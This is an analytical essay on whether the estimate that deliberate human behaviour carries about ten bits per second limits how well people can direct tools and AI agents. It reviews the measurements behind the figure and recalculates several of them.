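# Is ten bits per second the right measure of how well people can steer tools?

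## The argument from ten bits per second, and what has to be decided

People who type, speak, play fast video games or memorise packs of cards produce information at a rate that researchers can estimate in bits per second, the unit engineers use for internet connections. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, collected such estimates from most of a century of research and arrived at a typical figure of about ten. Both are neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, and they were interested in a puzzle about the brain. The senses gather around a billion bits per second, and nobody can explain why behaviour uses so few of them.

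People now cite the same number in arguments about tools, especially AI. The argument is that if people can make choices at only ten bits per second, a more powerful tool won't let them direct it any faster, and AI systems that direct themselves at machine speed will pull ahead. Some critics answer that a single choice can pick among rich results that a tool has already prepared. Others think people run short of good judgment about what to choose well before they run short of speed. Anyone deciding how to work with such tools needs to know which of these applies to them, because a faster way of giving instructions helps only if speed is what limits them.

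### Bits, entropy and throughput

The bit goes back to Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), which treats a message as one selection from a set of possible messages. A bit is the information someone gains on learning which of two equally likely possibilities holds. One toss of a fair coin gives one bit, and two tosses give two. Learning which of N equally likely possibilities holds gives log₂ N bits, so one roll of a fair die gives log₂ 6, or about 2.6. Shannon left meaning out because an engineer designing a telephone line has no use for it. Learning how a coin landed and learning whether a treaty was signed therefore each give one bit, provided the two outcomes were equally likely in each case.

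Outcomes are often not equally likely, which lowers the average number of bits needed to specify one. This average is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because heads is usually the right guess.

English text, like the bent coin, is partly predictable. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, Shannon asked a reader to guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, and gave the reader the right letter after each mistake. The reader got 89 of 129 characters right at the first attempt. Each letter would carry 4.7 bits if all 26 were equally likely, but it carries only about one bit for a reader who has seen the previous hundred or so letters.

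Entropy thus depends on what the person guessing already knows, and this can change a published rate considerably. In *R255*, a set of course notes on narratives about AI, Lawrence estimates that a person speaking 160 words per minute conveys about 2,000 bits per minute, which is 32 or 33 per second. Zheng and Meister get 13 bits per second for the same speaking speed. Both calculations are correct, but they assume different knowledge. Lawrence counts 12 bits per word, which is roughly the uncertainty left for a guesser who knows only how common each word is. Zheng and Meister count one bit per letter and five letters per word, which assumes the guesser has followed the whole talk.

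Applying entropy to a person requires a task, because dividing movements more finely always yields more bits, and only the task determines how fine the division should be. When someone types out a manuscript, for example, it matters which key they hit, but not whether the stroke takes 91 or 92 milliseconds. Zheng and Meister write the useful information as I = H(A) − H(A|C), where A is the actions the person might take in the next second and C is the context, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far. H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the context, and it is zero for error-free work. Throughput is this useful information per second, or the bits by which a person's behaviour settles the outcome of a task, leaving out irrelevant variation.

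Ten bits are enough to pick one of 1,024 equally likely options. Meister makes the same point in The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, where he says a typist could produce on the order of a thousand different strings of letters in the next second.

### What the senses take in, what a person chooses, what a tool does

When someone picks a film from a catalogue of 1,024, all equally likely, the choice conveys ten bits of information. The streaming service then sends high-definition video at about 5 million bits per second (The New York Times, 2024), or 36 billion bits over two hours. The light-sensitive cells in each of the viewer's eyes can pass on more than a billion bits per second. All three counts are right, but only the ten bits measure what the viewer controlled. The film-makers fixed the rest of the 36 billion, and the viewer will use hardly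 any of what the eyes deliver.

Much of the shock in popular accounts of the ten-bit figure comes from comparing it with a home Wi-Fi connection. This mistakenly compares a person's choices with a machine's traffic. The same mistake can also overstate people's control, for example by crediting a viewer who presses "play" with controlling billions of bits.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) describes something similar inside the body. A skilled solver turning a Rubik's cube decides a few times per second which face to move or which learned sequence to use. Grip, muscle coordination and correction by touch are intricate, but they carry out a decision already made and add nothing to the throughput.

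### The argument in premises

The argument that the rate caps what people can do with tools draws on several writers. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Deliberate control, meaning action that a person chooses and could report, passes about ten bits per second.
2. A tool serves a person only as far as that person directs it.
3. Better tools do not raise the rate at which a person can direct them.
4. AI systems can choose and act at far higher rates.
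5. Therefore, as the technology improves, the gap grows between what AI achieves by itself and what people achieve by directing tools.

Premises 1 and 3 together amount to the ten-bit ceiling, the claim that deliberate human throughput cannot go much above ten bits per second.

The best evidence for premise 4 comes from cases where people and machines do the same thing. Zheng and Meister cite StarCraft, a strategy video game in which organisers let programs play against people through the same interface only after slowing the programs to a human pace. They also predict that roads will be rebuilt for faster machine drivers, and that people should avoid them as snails should avoid highways. Larger ratios have been published, but they are weaker evidence. Slides by Lawrence (2026) compare 2,000 bits per minute for a person with 600 billion for a machine, a factor of 300 million, but the machine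 figure is a rate of data transfer and includes bits that play no part in any decision. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, bases the case on copying. Thousands of identical AI models can train on different data and pool what they learn by averaging the changes to their internal settings. People cannot match this advantage in learning by choosing faster.

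Premise 2 carries most of the weight, and two recent models show what it involves. Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, considers a person who hands a task to an AI agent, that is, an AI model that carries out a task in many steps, using software tools, with little human input. Leverage is the hours of human work the agent replaces, divided by the hours the person spends specifying the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. As agents improve and remember more about the person's projects, Loosmore expects questions and review to shrink towards nothing. Specification cannot, because the person still has to convey whatever is new about the task. The highest possible leverage on one task is then

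L = (hours replaced × human input rate) / (bits of new information).

Suppose a task replaces 40 hours of work and contains 36,000 bits the agent could not have guessed. At ten bits per second, the person needs an hour to convey them, so leverage cannot exceed 40 however well the agent does the work. Loosmore himself puts the limit for speech nearer 20 bits per second, which would double that cap. But leverage also depends on how much work the task replaces and how much information the agent needs from the person. If the agent can guess half of the 36,000 bits from earlier projects, leverage doubles while the person works no faster. The cap applies only to single tasks, since a person can convey instructions once and the agent can reuse them a hundred times. Nobody has yet measured the new information in a real task, which Loosmore lists among the open problems.

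Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, reaches a harsher result. The paper models a task as a series of decisions, a fixed share of which the person must make because the agent cannot predict what the person wants. A task with twice as many decisions therefore takes twice the human effort. Better agents lower the effort per decision, but total effort still grows in proportion to the task until the agent needs no help at all. Liang acknowledges that this proportionality follows from the assumptions and would fail if agents learned the person's wishes while working. The paper's simulations run the model's own rules, so they confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about actual work.

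Both models show that premise 2 is ambiguous. In its weaker sense, it means that a tool given no direction will not reliably produce what its user wanted, which is hard to deny. The conclusion requires a stronger sense, in which a tool's benefit grows only in proportion to the bits of direction it receives, so that a fixed rate means a fixed benefit. Loosmore's formula does not imply this, since leverage can rise through the other two terms.

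Critics reject different steps of the argument. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, disputes the measurement. He told The New York Times that the count leaves out the unconscious signals that keep people upright and walking, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". But he found the case for conscious tasks "pretty airtight", so his objection only limits premise 1 to deliberate control.

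People who hope to raise the rate through practice, better codes or brain implants dispute premise 3. One of them is Elon Musk, who complains of a "bandwidth problem" between people and computers. In Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador doubts that any neural engineering will get past the limit. Jiang expects real gains where an implant bypasses a damaged pathway, but strongly diminishing returns after that.

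Jiang's account also weakens the link between bits and control that premise 2 depends on. A short sentence can convey a great deal to a listener who shares the speaker's language, history and surroundings, because the speaker only has to refer to what both already know. Zheng and Meister concede that a robot, too, needs only a few words of command if it predicts its user's likely requests.

A different objection accepts all four premises but denies that rate is the input people run short of. In *The Orchestration Tax is You* (2026), the software engineer Addy Osmani describes running many coding agents at once and finding that his judgment did not increase with their number. Judgment here means the ability to tell which goals, problems or results are worth having. It is easy to confuse with rate because both belong to one person and work on one thing at a time, but typing twice as fast does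 not make someone's judgment twice as good.

### A limit on everyone, or an explanation of what people achieve

Steering a tool means making choices that bring its results closer to what the person wants. Calling ten bits per second the measure of how well people steer could mean that the rate sets an upper limit for everyone, or that it explains how much people achieve. The first claim can be true even if the second is false.

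Shannon made a related distinction between a channel's capacity and its use. A teletype with 32 symbols carries five bits per symbol, so at n symbols per second its maximum rate is 5n bits per second. The actual rate depends on what the operator feeds in. People also mostly work below capacity. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers, described in The New York Times, found an average typing speed of 51 words per minute, while a small minority reached 120 or more. At one bit per letter, the average typist produces a little over four bits per second. Zheng and Meister themselves think people need the full ten only in worst-case situations.

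Jean-Dominique Bauby's memoir *The Diving Bell and the Butterfly* separates the two claims more sharply. A stroke left Bauby, the editor of French *Elle*, able to move only his left eyelid, and he dictated the book by blinking. Lawrence gives the details: two minutes per word, four hours a day, ten months, which works out at six bits per minute, about a hundredth of the ten-bit rate. If Bauby worked every day, that makes some 36,000 words, which a fast typist could copy in five hours. The rate certainly limited him, since it cost him most of a year. It does not explain why the book was worth reading, and the typist's hundredfold advantage would not produce another one. (Bauby could compose in his head between blinks, so the rate of dictation is not the rate of his thinking.)

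If the ceiling is nearly the same for everyone, it also cannot explain large differences between two people who use the same tool. To support the explanatory claim, someone would have to show that achievement rises and falls with throughput when the tool stays the same. It obviously does in copy-typing, but Zheng and Meister's survey compares rates across tasks and does not address whether it does in open-ended work. To refute the upper limit, someone would instead have to show a person deliberately controlling something at well above ten bits per second.

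### An eight-hour day directing AI agents

The calculations can all use one example, a person who spends an eight-hour day directing AI agents that write software. The person tells the agents what to build, answers their questions and checks whether the results are as intended. The agents write the code, run it and report back.

An eight-hour day has 28,800 seconds, so at ten bits per second the person can settle at most 288,000 bits. That is 36 kilobytes of stored data, or about 57,600 words of English text at one bit per letter, which is what a typist would produce in the same eight hours at 120 words per minute without a break. This upper bound is generous because nobody gives instructions for eight hours without stopping to read or think.

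The rate limits this person if doubling it, with everything else unchanged, would make the software noticeably better by the end of the day. The same test applies to the other possible limits, judgment and the speed of checking.

The more agents a person runs, the fewer bits they can give each one. Julien Danjou, a chief executive, describes running his company with AI in *The Human Is the New Bottleneck*. On a busy day he has between five and twenty agents at work, few of them on code, and each comes back to him within a couple of minutes. If twenty agents return every two minutes, the person has six seconds for each, or 60 bits, which is about a dozen words. With five agents, each gets 240 bits, or about 48 words. A dozen words are enough for "fix the login bug the way we fixed the last one", provided the agent remembers the last one, but far too few to describe a new product. These figures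 also leave out the time needed to read what the agents wrote, and in Osmani's experience review is the step that holds up all the others.

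## Counting the bits in what a person does

The budget of 288,000 bits for an eight-hour day assumes ten bits per second, so its usefulness depends on how researchers arrived at that rate. Zheng and Meister take the entropy of the actions that matter to a task and divide it by the time taken. The results depend mainly on which task they choose, what probabilities they assign to the actions, and when they start and stop timing.

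### Typing, a Rubik's cube and a pack of cards

An expert copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute types ten letters per second, or 10 bits per second at one bit per letter. If all 26 letters were equally likely, the same keystrokes would carry 47 bits per second, but typing speed drops sharply when the text is a random string of letters. Experts evidently rely on the predictability of English, so one bit per letter is the fairer count.

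To test whether slow fingers explain the typist's rate, Zheng and Meister looked at contests in which people take in information first and move afterwards. In blindfolded cube solving, the competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it from memory. A cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, and the base-2 logarithm of that number gives 65 bits. Tommy Cherry, who set a record of 12.78 seconds in 2023, spent about 5.5 seconds of that on inspection, so he took in 65 / 5.5 = 11.8 bits per second. Turning the cube took him only a little longer than inspecting it. Zheng and Meister argue that if the hands were much slower than the eyes and brain, turning would take up most of the time.

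A cuber also has to remember the cube for about ten seconds, so memory might limit the rate. In Speed Cards, competitors memorise a shuffled pack and begin to recall its order only five minutes after first seeing it. A pack has 52! possible orders, or about 2²²⁶. The 2018 record holder studied the pack for 12.74 seconds, a rate of 226 / 12.74 = 17.7 bits per second, so the much longer wait did not lower the rate. In 5 Minute Binary, which also tests memory, the record holder memorised 1,467 ones and zeros in five minutes, or 4.9 bits per second, less than a third of the Speed Cards rate.

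In all these contests, Zheng and Meister time only the studying. If we time Cherry until he finishes the cube, the same 65 bits take 12.78 seconds and the rate falls to 5.1 bits per second. This rate is more relevant to steering, because a tool receives nothing until the person acts.

### The published rates, recounted

The rates in Zheng and Meister's full list range from about 5 to 50 bits per second. A few do not follow from the inputs Zheng and Meister give, or are calculated with a different method from the one they use for typing. The last column of the table below gives recalculated values for those entries.

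| Task | Time span | Published bits per second | Recount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 5 minutes | 4.9 | |
| Pressing the key that matches a lamp | minutes | about 5 | |
| Tetris, top players | minutes | about 7 | 16 to 21 |
| Typing English | minutes to hours | 10 | |
| StarCraft, professional players | minutes | 10 | 16.7 |
| Moving the arm between targets | 15 seconds | 10 to 12 | |
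| Inspecting a cube before solving it blindfolded | 5.5 seconds | 11.8 | |
| Listening to English | minutes to hours | about 13 | |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 12.74 seconds | 17.7 | |
| Reading English | minutes | 28 to 45 | about 20 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | under a minute | 39 | about 13 |
| Recognising drawings at a glance | half a second | 30 to 50 | 20 to 40 |

In Tetris, players fit falling pieces into rows. The most versatile piece has four orientations and nine positions, which gives 36 placements, or log₂ 36 = 5.2 bits. The best players place three or four pieces per second, so the rate should be 16 to 21 bits per second. This is an upper bound, since a good player would never consider most of the placements. For StarCraft, Zheng and Meister multiply 1,000 actions per minute by one bit per action and get 16.7 bits per second in their text, but their table lists 10. The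 one bit per action is a guess based on the figure for English letters, and they think it is generous.

The reading figure comes from eye movements. A reader's gaze rests on a spot for 200 to 250 milliseconds and covers seven to nine letters, which gives 28 to 45 letters per second, or 336 to 540 words per minute. But Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, put the usual speed for non-fiction at 238 words per minute, or about 20 letters per second. Zheng and Meister write that speed readers can triple their rate to 700 words per minute, at some cost in comprehension, which implies nearly the same usual speed.

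The highest rate comes from an experiment that Sziklai published in 1956. Fifty people saw 16 line drawings for half a second. All recognised at least one drawing, most recognised two, and one person recognised three. If each drawing shows one of 1,000 common nouns, recognising it yields ten bits. (Zheng and Meister write 20 bits per drawing, but that is the total for two drawings.) Two drawings in half a second make 40 bits per second. However, half a second is how long the drawings were visible, and the result does not show that anyone could keep recognising four drawings per second for a minute.

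With these changes, every rate except the one for glimpsed drawings lies between about 5 and 21 bits per second. That supports "about ten" rather better than the published range does, and it fits Zheng and Meister's warning that many of their estimates could be off by a factor of two either way, but it does not make ten an exact limit. The list also mixes record performances with comfortable ones. The listening rate, for example, comes from a recommended speed for narrating lessons, not from a test of how much a listener can take in.

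Laboratory tests of a single ability often give lower numbers. In the lamp task, which Hick and Hyman studied in the early 1950s, reaction time rises by the same amount each time the number of possible lamps doubles, so each extra bit costs the same extra time. Fitts found a similar rule for aimed movements:

time = a + b log₂(1 + D/W),

where D is the distance to the target, W is the target's width, and a and b depend on the person and the device. Each bit of difficulty costs b seconds, so the rate is 1/b. It reached 10 to 12 bits per second for practised people moving their forearms. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports only 4.8 to 6.4 for an ordinary computer mouse, so someone who steers by pointing and clicking has roughly half the rate of an expert typist. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control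 Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied how uncertain the stimuli were and how briefly they appeared. From the accuracy of the answers, they put the capacity for selecting and prioritising information at 3 to 4 bits per second.

### Why speech comes out at both 13 and 39

Coupé and colleagues (2019) analysed recordings of speech in 17 languages. They multiplied syllables per second by the average information per syllable and got about 39 bits per second. The rate is similar across languages because those spoken with more syllables per second carry less information per syllable. Zheng and Meister's figure of 13 bits per second is for English and is based on letters.

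The syllable method gives a rate three times the letter-based one because it leaves in much of the redundancy that a listener can use to guess what comes next. Coupé and colleagues acknowledge that the true rate is lower. Moore (2025), in *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison*, gives 39 bits per second for the sounds of language and, from work by Bergey and DeDeo, about 13 for the words. The estimate for words is separate from the letter-based one, so their agreement is reassuring.

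Despite these differences, comparisons still hold when both rates are counted by the same method. Dictating at 160 words per minute conveys about three times as much as typing at the average 51, whether each letter counts as one bit or two. But comparing speech at 39 bits per second with expert typing at 10, figures that come from different methods, makes speech look four times as fast when it is only a third faster.

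Mixing methods of counting bits also gives wrong answers about how long it takes to instruct an AI agent. Suppose a task needs 36,000 bits of instruction at one bit per letter, which is 7,200 words. Saying them at a normal pace takes 45 minutes, but dividing 36,000 by Coupé's 39 bits per second gives about 15 minutes. The bits a task needs and the bits a person supplies have to be counted with the same assumption about what the receiver already knows.

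### A billion bits per second from the senses

Zheng and Meister base their sensory figure on a single cone, a cell in the eye that responds to colour and daylight. A cone's voltage has a range of about 100 millivolts and noise of about one millivolt, and it can change about 20 times per second. Shannon's formula for a noisy channel gives log₂(100²) × 20, or about 270 bits per second, so the six million cones in one eye can together carry 1.6 billion bits per second.

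The total is much smaller at the optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. If each carries 50 impulses per second at two bits per impulse, the nerve can carry at most 100 million bits per second. Xie and Alanwar cite recordings from guinea pig retinas that imply about 10 million when scaled up to the human eye. Popular accounts vary even more. In Caltech's *Thinking Slowly*, Meister speaks of ten bits out of "the trillion" that the senses take in, but a trillion is a thousand times the figure in his own paper.

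Even at 10 million bits per second, the eye's rate is 200,000 times the 50 bits per second of the fastest behaviour on the list. But Zheng and Meister count only what matters to the task when they measure behaviour, while for the senses they count everything the cells could transmit, including irrelevant details such as the colour of a typist's desk. The ratio therefore shows how much the brain discards, but it gives no reason to think that a person who discarded less would steer a tool better.

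### Movements nobody decides on

Sauerbrei told The New York Times that the count misses the signals people use to stand and walk. He and J. Andrew Pruszynski made the objection formally in a 2025 *Nature Neuroscience* Comment, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*. According to Xie and Alanwar's summary, Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept the limit for deliberate cognition but add that the unconscious control of movement engages most neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's throughput.

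Zheng and Meister's formula can count corrections made during a movement. If the task is to cross rough ground without falling, each correction of the foot changes the outcome and so counts as useful information. Their survey includes no such task. Jiang likewise holds that adjustments during a movement add bits when they alter the choices open to the person. The number of neurons at work is weaker evidence of a high bit rate, because the original puzzle is that billions of neurons produce so few bits.

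In *Let Us Dance Just a Little Bit More*, Roos, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2011) measured the information in whole-body movement. They reasoned that people who can accurately repeat a complicated movement must be controlling it. An infant's movements can look just as complicated, but the infant cannot repeat them. The researchers recorded a professional dancer with 37 markers on her body performing each ballet sequence twice. They predicted each position from the two frames before it, so that steady motion added no information, and then measured how closely the unpredicted changes in the two performances matched. If these changes have a correlation of ρ, each frame contributes −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) bits for every independent component of the movement.

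At 120 frames per second, this came to 640 bits per second for a slow adagio and 1,653 for a sequence of large jumps. Pairs of unrelated sequences gave values near zero or below, as they should. The method may undercount, because the researchers stretched the recordings to line them up, which removed the information in the dancer's timing.

The dancer moved deliberately, but her result does not establish that people can exceed the ten-bit ceiling. The formula counts every movement with similar statistics as one she could have performed instead, and the experiment did not test whether she could. She chose her own sequences, knew them well, and repeated each one. Once she had chosen a sequence, her training and the mechanics of her body could reproduce much of the detail without further decisions. To test the ceiling, an experimenter would need to call for unpredictable movements from a very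 large set, one after another, and count how many the dancer got right.

Roos and colleagues therefore show how precisely a trained body carries out a plan, rather than how fast a person makes plans. The difference could matter for a tool that responds to the whole body, but it matters little to someone directing software agents from a chair, because the agents receive none of the signals that keep the person upright.

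### Visual detail and unconscious learning

Another objection is that people who glance at a street seem to see sharp detail everywhere, which should amount to far more than ten bits. Zheng and Meister reply that much of this sharpness is an illusion, which psychologists call subjective inflation. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, but they overlook this because they can look directly at anything they want to see clearly. Someone who stares at one letter on a page can make out only a few letters on either side, and dinner guests who close their eyes have trouble describing the table in front of them.

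Zheng and Meister calculate that feats of visual memory do not break the limit either. One artist draws whole cityscapes after a helicopter flight. If he correctly remembers 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 possible styles, that makes 10,000 bits over a 45-minute flight, or about 4 per second. A 1970 report is harder to explain. It describes a person who could remember a random pattern of 100 × 100 dots well enough to combine it with a second pattern seen on a different day. Each pattern was shown for two minutes, which implies about 83 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because the brain merges the signals from the two eyes at a very early stage, and because no later study has supported it. A single unrepeated case is poor evidence against the limit, although they doubt it partly because it would be so surprising.

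People might also learn unconsciously from what they see. Zheng and Meister discuss a well-known experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes. The kittens saw only edges within about 20 degrees of vertical, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180, and their visual cortex partly reorganised. Narrowing the range conveys log₂(180/40), or about two bits. Other regularities in natural scenes, such as the mix of colours, also take few bits to describe, because they are much the same across the visual field.

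This reply shows only that one well-studied kind of unconscious learning needs very little information. It cannot set a limit for every other kind. Zheng and Meister concede that a faster unconscious route is conceivable, though they know of no convincing proposal for one.

### Whether the figure measures consciousness

The tasks behind the figure of ten bits per second measure how well a person's actions fit what the task required. A typist's keystrokes count in full even if she is thinking about lunch. A vivid memory that doesn't change what she types adds nothing to the count. Many writers still treat the figure as the speed of conscious thought, which the tasks don't measure. *Electromagnetic field theories of conscious experience*, a review of theories that link consciousness to the brain's electromagnetic field, presents it as the capacity behind "cognition and reportable thought".

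Zheng and Meister go beyond their measurements when they call the feeling of a much richer inner life an illusion. They point out that people follow only one conversation at a party, that a second task has to wait while the brain handles the first, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time. This is good evidence that deliberate thinking is sequential, but it doesn't show how much information each thought contains. Jiang considers the size of any faster internal stream an open empirical question. A keyboard or microphone couldn't use such a stream, because it picks up only what a person does.

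Older estimates of the "bandwidth of consciousness", mostly between 40 and 60 bits per second, are still cited. One source is Manfred Zimmermann's chapter in the textbook *Human Physiology* (1989). It puts vision at 10 million bits per second, touch at 1 million, hearing and smell at 100,000 each, taste at 1,000, and conscious processing at a maximum of about 40. The Danish science writer Tor Nørretranders made such numbers famous in *The User Illusion* (1991).

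Later writers have repeated these figures without new measurements. *Searching for the Majority*, a paper on voluntary control, cites *Encyclopaedia Britannica* for 11 million bits per second coming in and up to 50 being processed consciously. *You Are in Control of Your State* (2026) puts conscious processing at 40 to 60 bits per second and compares this with 10¹¹ nerve impulses per second from the senses. That ratio has little meaning because it divides nerve impulses by bits.

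The sensory figures in these tables belong to a tradition of estimating how much information nerves can carry. Xie and Alanwar trace it to Jacobson, who in the 1950s estimated the ear's capacity at about 8,000 bits per second, or roughly 0.3 for each fibre of the auditory nerve. Zimmermann's figure for hearing is twelve times as high, which suggests the estimates were rough.

The basis for the 40 conscious bits is less clear. Researchers in the 1950s could not count bits of experience, but they had experiments on behaviour, including Hick's lamps at about 5 bits per second and Sziklai's drawings at 30 to 50. The conscious figure falls within that range, so it was probably an estimate of behaviour too. If so, the difference between 40 and 10 is about as large as that between the two figures for speech, and may have the same cause.

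## Checking whether the rate can be raised by practice, better codes or a brain implant

Premise 3 of the argument, that better tools do not raise the rate at which a person can direct them, is the easiest to test by experiment. In the 1950s psychologists trained people to press keys in response to lamps, to see how practice affected the rate. More recently, surgeons have placed electrodes in the brains of paralysed people, which bypasses the hands and mouth. If either approach raised someone's rate far above ten bits per second, that would show that the limit comes from untrained fingers and ordinary keyboards.

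### How a slope became a bit rate

In 1952 Hick ran the lamp task with up to ten lamps and found that reaction times fitted

time = b log₂(n + 1),

where n is the number of equally likely lamps and b is a constant. The added 1 allows for the person's uncertainty about when a lamp will light. Hick concluded that people gain information at a constant average rate of about five bits per second, which makes b about a fifth of a second.

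A year later Ray Hyman found ways to change the number of bits without changing the number of lamps. He made some lamps light more often than others, or made certain lamps likely to follow one another, and both changes lower the entropy. Reaction times still fell close to a straight line,

time = a + bH,

where H is the entropy in bits and a is the time that any response takes, however easy the choice. This was stronger evidence than Hick's, because the bits seemed to govern the time even when people faced the same lamps and keys.

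Fitts extended the idea to aimed movements in 1954. He measured difficulty as log₂(2D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. A later revision uses log₂(1 + D/W). For a target one centimetre wide and eight centimetres away, the original gives 4 bits and the revision 3.2, so the choice of formula can change a published pointing rate by about a fifth.

Psychologists took these straight lines as evidence that a person works like a telephone line with a capacity of 1/b bits per second. Lappin and Bell (2021), in *Form and Function in Information for Visual Perception*, put one early slope at 174 milliseconds per bit, or 5.75 bits per second. But Vertegaal, Tarun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Interactive Inference* that Shannon's formula gives the capacity of a channel, while Hick's and Fitts's formulas predict a time. That time includes the fixed time a, which makes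 the actual rate lower than 1/b. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.2 seconds per bit, choosing among eight lamps yields three bits in 0.8 seconds, which is 3.75 bits per second rather than the five suggested by the slope.

The two figures can differ by much more. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019), people saw sequences of 1,500 patterns, each with one or two of five squares lit in red, and pressed the matching keys. Only some patterns could follow any given one, and the next pattern carried more bits when more patterns were possible. Each extra bit added 32 milliseconds to the reaction time. Treated as a channel capacity, that would be 31 bits per second, six times Hick's figure. But where four patterns could follow, a response carried only two bits, so reaching that rate would take more than 15 responses per second, and nobody reacts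 to new patterns that fast. The slope measures only the time each extra bit adds, whereas throughput is the total number of bits divided by the total time.

### Vibrating keys and long practice

Two experiments published in 1959 flattened Hick's slope, which shows that the nervous system does not fix it. In one, J. A. Leonard had people rest their fingers on keys and press whichever key vibrated. Their reaction times barely grew with the number of keys. They didn't have to work out which key went with which signal, because they felt the vibration in the finger that had to respond.

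If we read a flat line as a measure of channel capacity, it would imply an unlimited rate, which is absurd. The rate calculated over the whole response time is unremarkable. Eight keys give three bits per press, so someone who pressed a key every quarter of a second would reach 12 bits per second.

G. H. Mowbray and M. V. Rhoades found that after tens of thousands of practice trials, choosing among four options took no longer than choosing between two. A choice among four conveys two bits and a choice between two conveys one, so practice had doubled the information conveyed in the same time. Teaching slides from Hanover College present Mowbray's finding as directly conflicting with Hick's.

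Eye movements are another exception. *Effect of uncertainty on the time course for selection* (Berryhill, Kveraga and colleagues, 2005) cites experiments in which the delay before people moved their eyes to a target did not depend on how many targets were possible, and was no shorter when people knew the target in advance. But looking at something that has just appeared is close to automatic, so this is weaker evidence about deliberate control.

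These exceptions matter to anyone who designs controls for a tool. Adding commands to a keyboard raises the rate if each extra bit adds almost no time to a choice, but gains little if each extra bit adds as much time as the last. Practice and a natural match between signal and response help, but doubling the bits in each choice means squaring the number of options. Four bits need 16 options, eight need 256, and sixteen need 65,536, and the person has to know every option well enough to pick it without hesitating.

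Practice also pays less the longer it goes on. The usual formula, which Vertegaal and colleagues derive from work by Snoddy, is

time = k x⁻ʳ + c,

where x is the number of trials, k and r depend on the task, and c is a floor that no training removes. If r is 0.3, for example, ten times as many trials halve the part of the time that lies above the floor. Typing shows roughly where this leads. The fastest touch-typists reach about 200 words per minute, or 16.7 bits per second, which is about four times the average speed.

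### Chunks and better codes

George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956) distinguishes two limits on the mind that are measured in different units. When people have to identify tones that differ only in pitch, they are nearly perfect with five or six tones and make more mistakes as the number grows. This limit is between two and three bits per judgment.

Immediate memory, by contrast, is limited by the number of chunks rather than the number of bits. A chunk is a familiar pattern that memory handles as one item. People can repeat back about seven items, whether these are binary digits at one bit each, decimal digits at 3.3 bits or words at about ten. Later researchers put the limit nearer four chunks, and it varies with the material.

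People can therefore remember more bits by learning bigger chunks. Miller described a man who taught himself to recode binary digits, for example by treating 101 as 5, and could then repeat back about 40 of them. Five binary digits can form 32 patterns, and anyone who has learned a name for each can remember 40 digits as eight chunks.

This increased how much he could hold, but not necessarily how fast he could take it in, since recoding takes time too. Memory champions use much more elaborate codes. In one that Zheng and Meister describe, the champion imagines walking through a familiar neighbourhood and places an item at each stop. The record for memorising binary digits is still only 4.9 bits per second.

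Whether a code is easy to use also depends on what its users expect. In another experiment by Lynn and colleagues, exactly four patterns could follow each pattern, so every response carried two bits. But people reacted faster when a sequence stayed within a cluster of closely linked patterns than when it crossed into another. Lynn and colleagues propose that people learn the sequence imprecisely and blur together patterns that often occur near each other, so a jump between clusters surprises them more than it should. On average, the information a person perceives is the true entropy plus a penalty for mistaken expectations.

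A good code carries many bits and keeps this penalty small. Natural language already does both fairly well. Lynn and colleagues mapped which nouns follow which in Shakespeare and found 6.2 bits per step, with an estimated penalty of 1.7. A randomly rewired network of the same size had 4.2 bits per step and a penalty of 2.2. To direct a tool faster, an invented code would have to outperform language, which is already efficient and which the user has practised since childhood.

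### Why psychologists stopped counting bits

In 2003 the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce asked what had happened to information theory in psychology, where few people still used it. According to *From Efficient Coding to Information Gain*, his account was that researchers had struggled to measure how uncertain people felt and to connect uncertainty with how good or bad the outcomes were. Lynn's clusters illustrate the first difficulty, since people reacted differently to patterns that carried the same number of bits.

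Hamlet illustrates the second. Angle notes in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that Hamlet spends a whole soliloquy choosing between two options. The choice is at most one bit, and he is slow because of what is at stake.

Luce also objected that information theory treats options as interchangeable labels. Lappin and Bell similarly complain that the measure depends only on whether two signals are the same or different, and not on their order, distance or resemblance. Choosing from a menu of eight nearly identical icons counts as three bits, the same as choosing from eight distinct ones, though most people would choose faster from the distinct ones. The theory also assumes that sender and receiver know all the possible signals beforehand, which is true of Hick's lamps but seldom of an open-ended project.

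Lappin and Bell still think perception has a maximum rate, and describe two experiments that support this. In one, people watched between two and eight randomly moving objects and responded when one of them began to move in a regular way. The researchers counted one bit each time the share of trials without a response halved, and estimated a maximum of about 28 bits per second for a single object. The other experiment, which used up to six coloured "planes", gave about 21. These are peaks within a fraction of a second, in sessions that people spent mostly waiting, so they are not evidence of sustained throughput above ten. Doubling the number of objects halved the rate of recognition for each one, which is a more useful result for someone supervising several AI agents.

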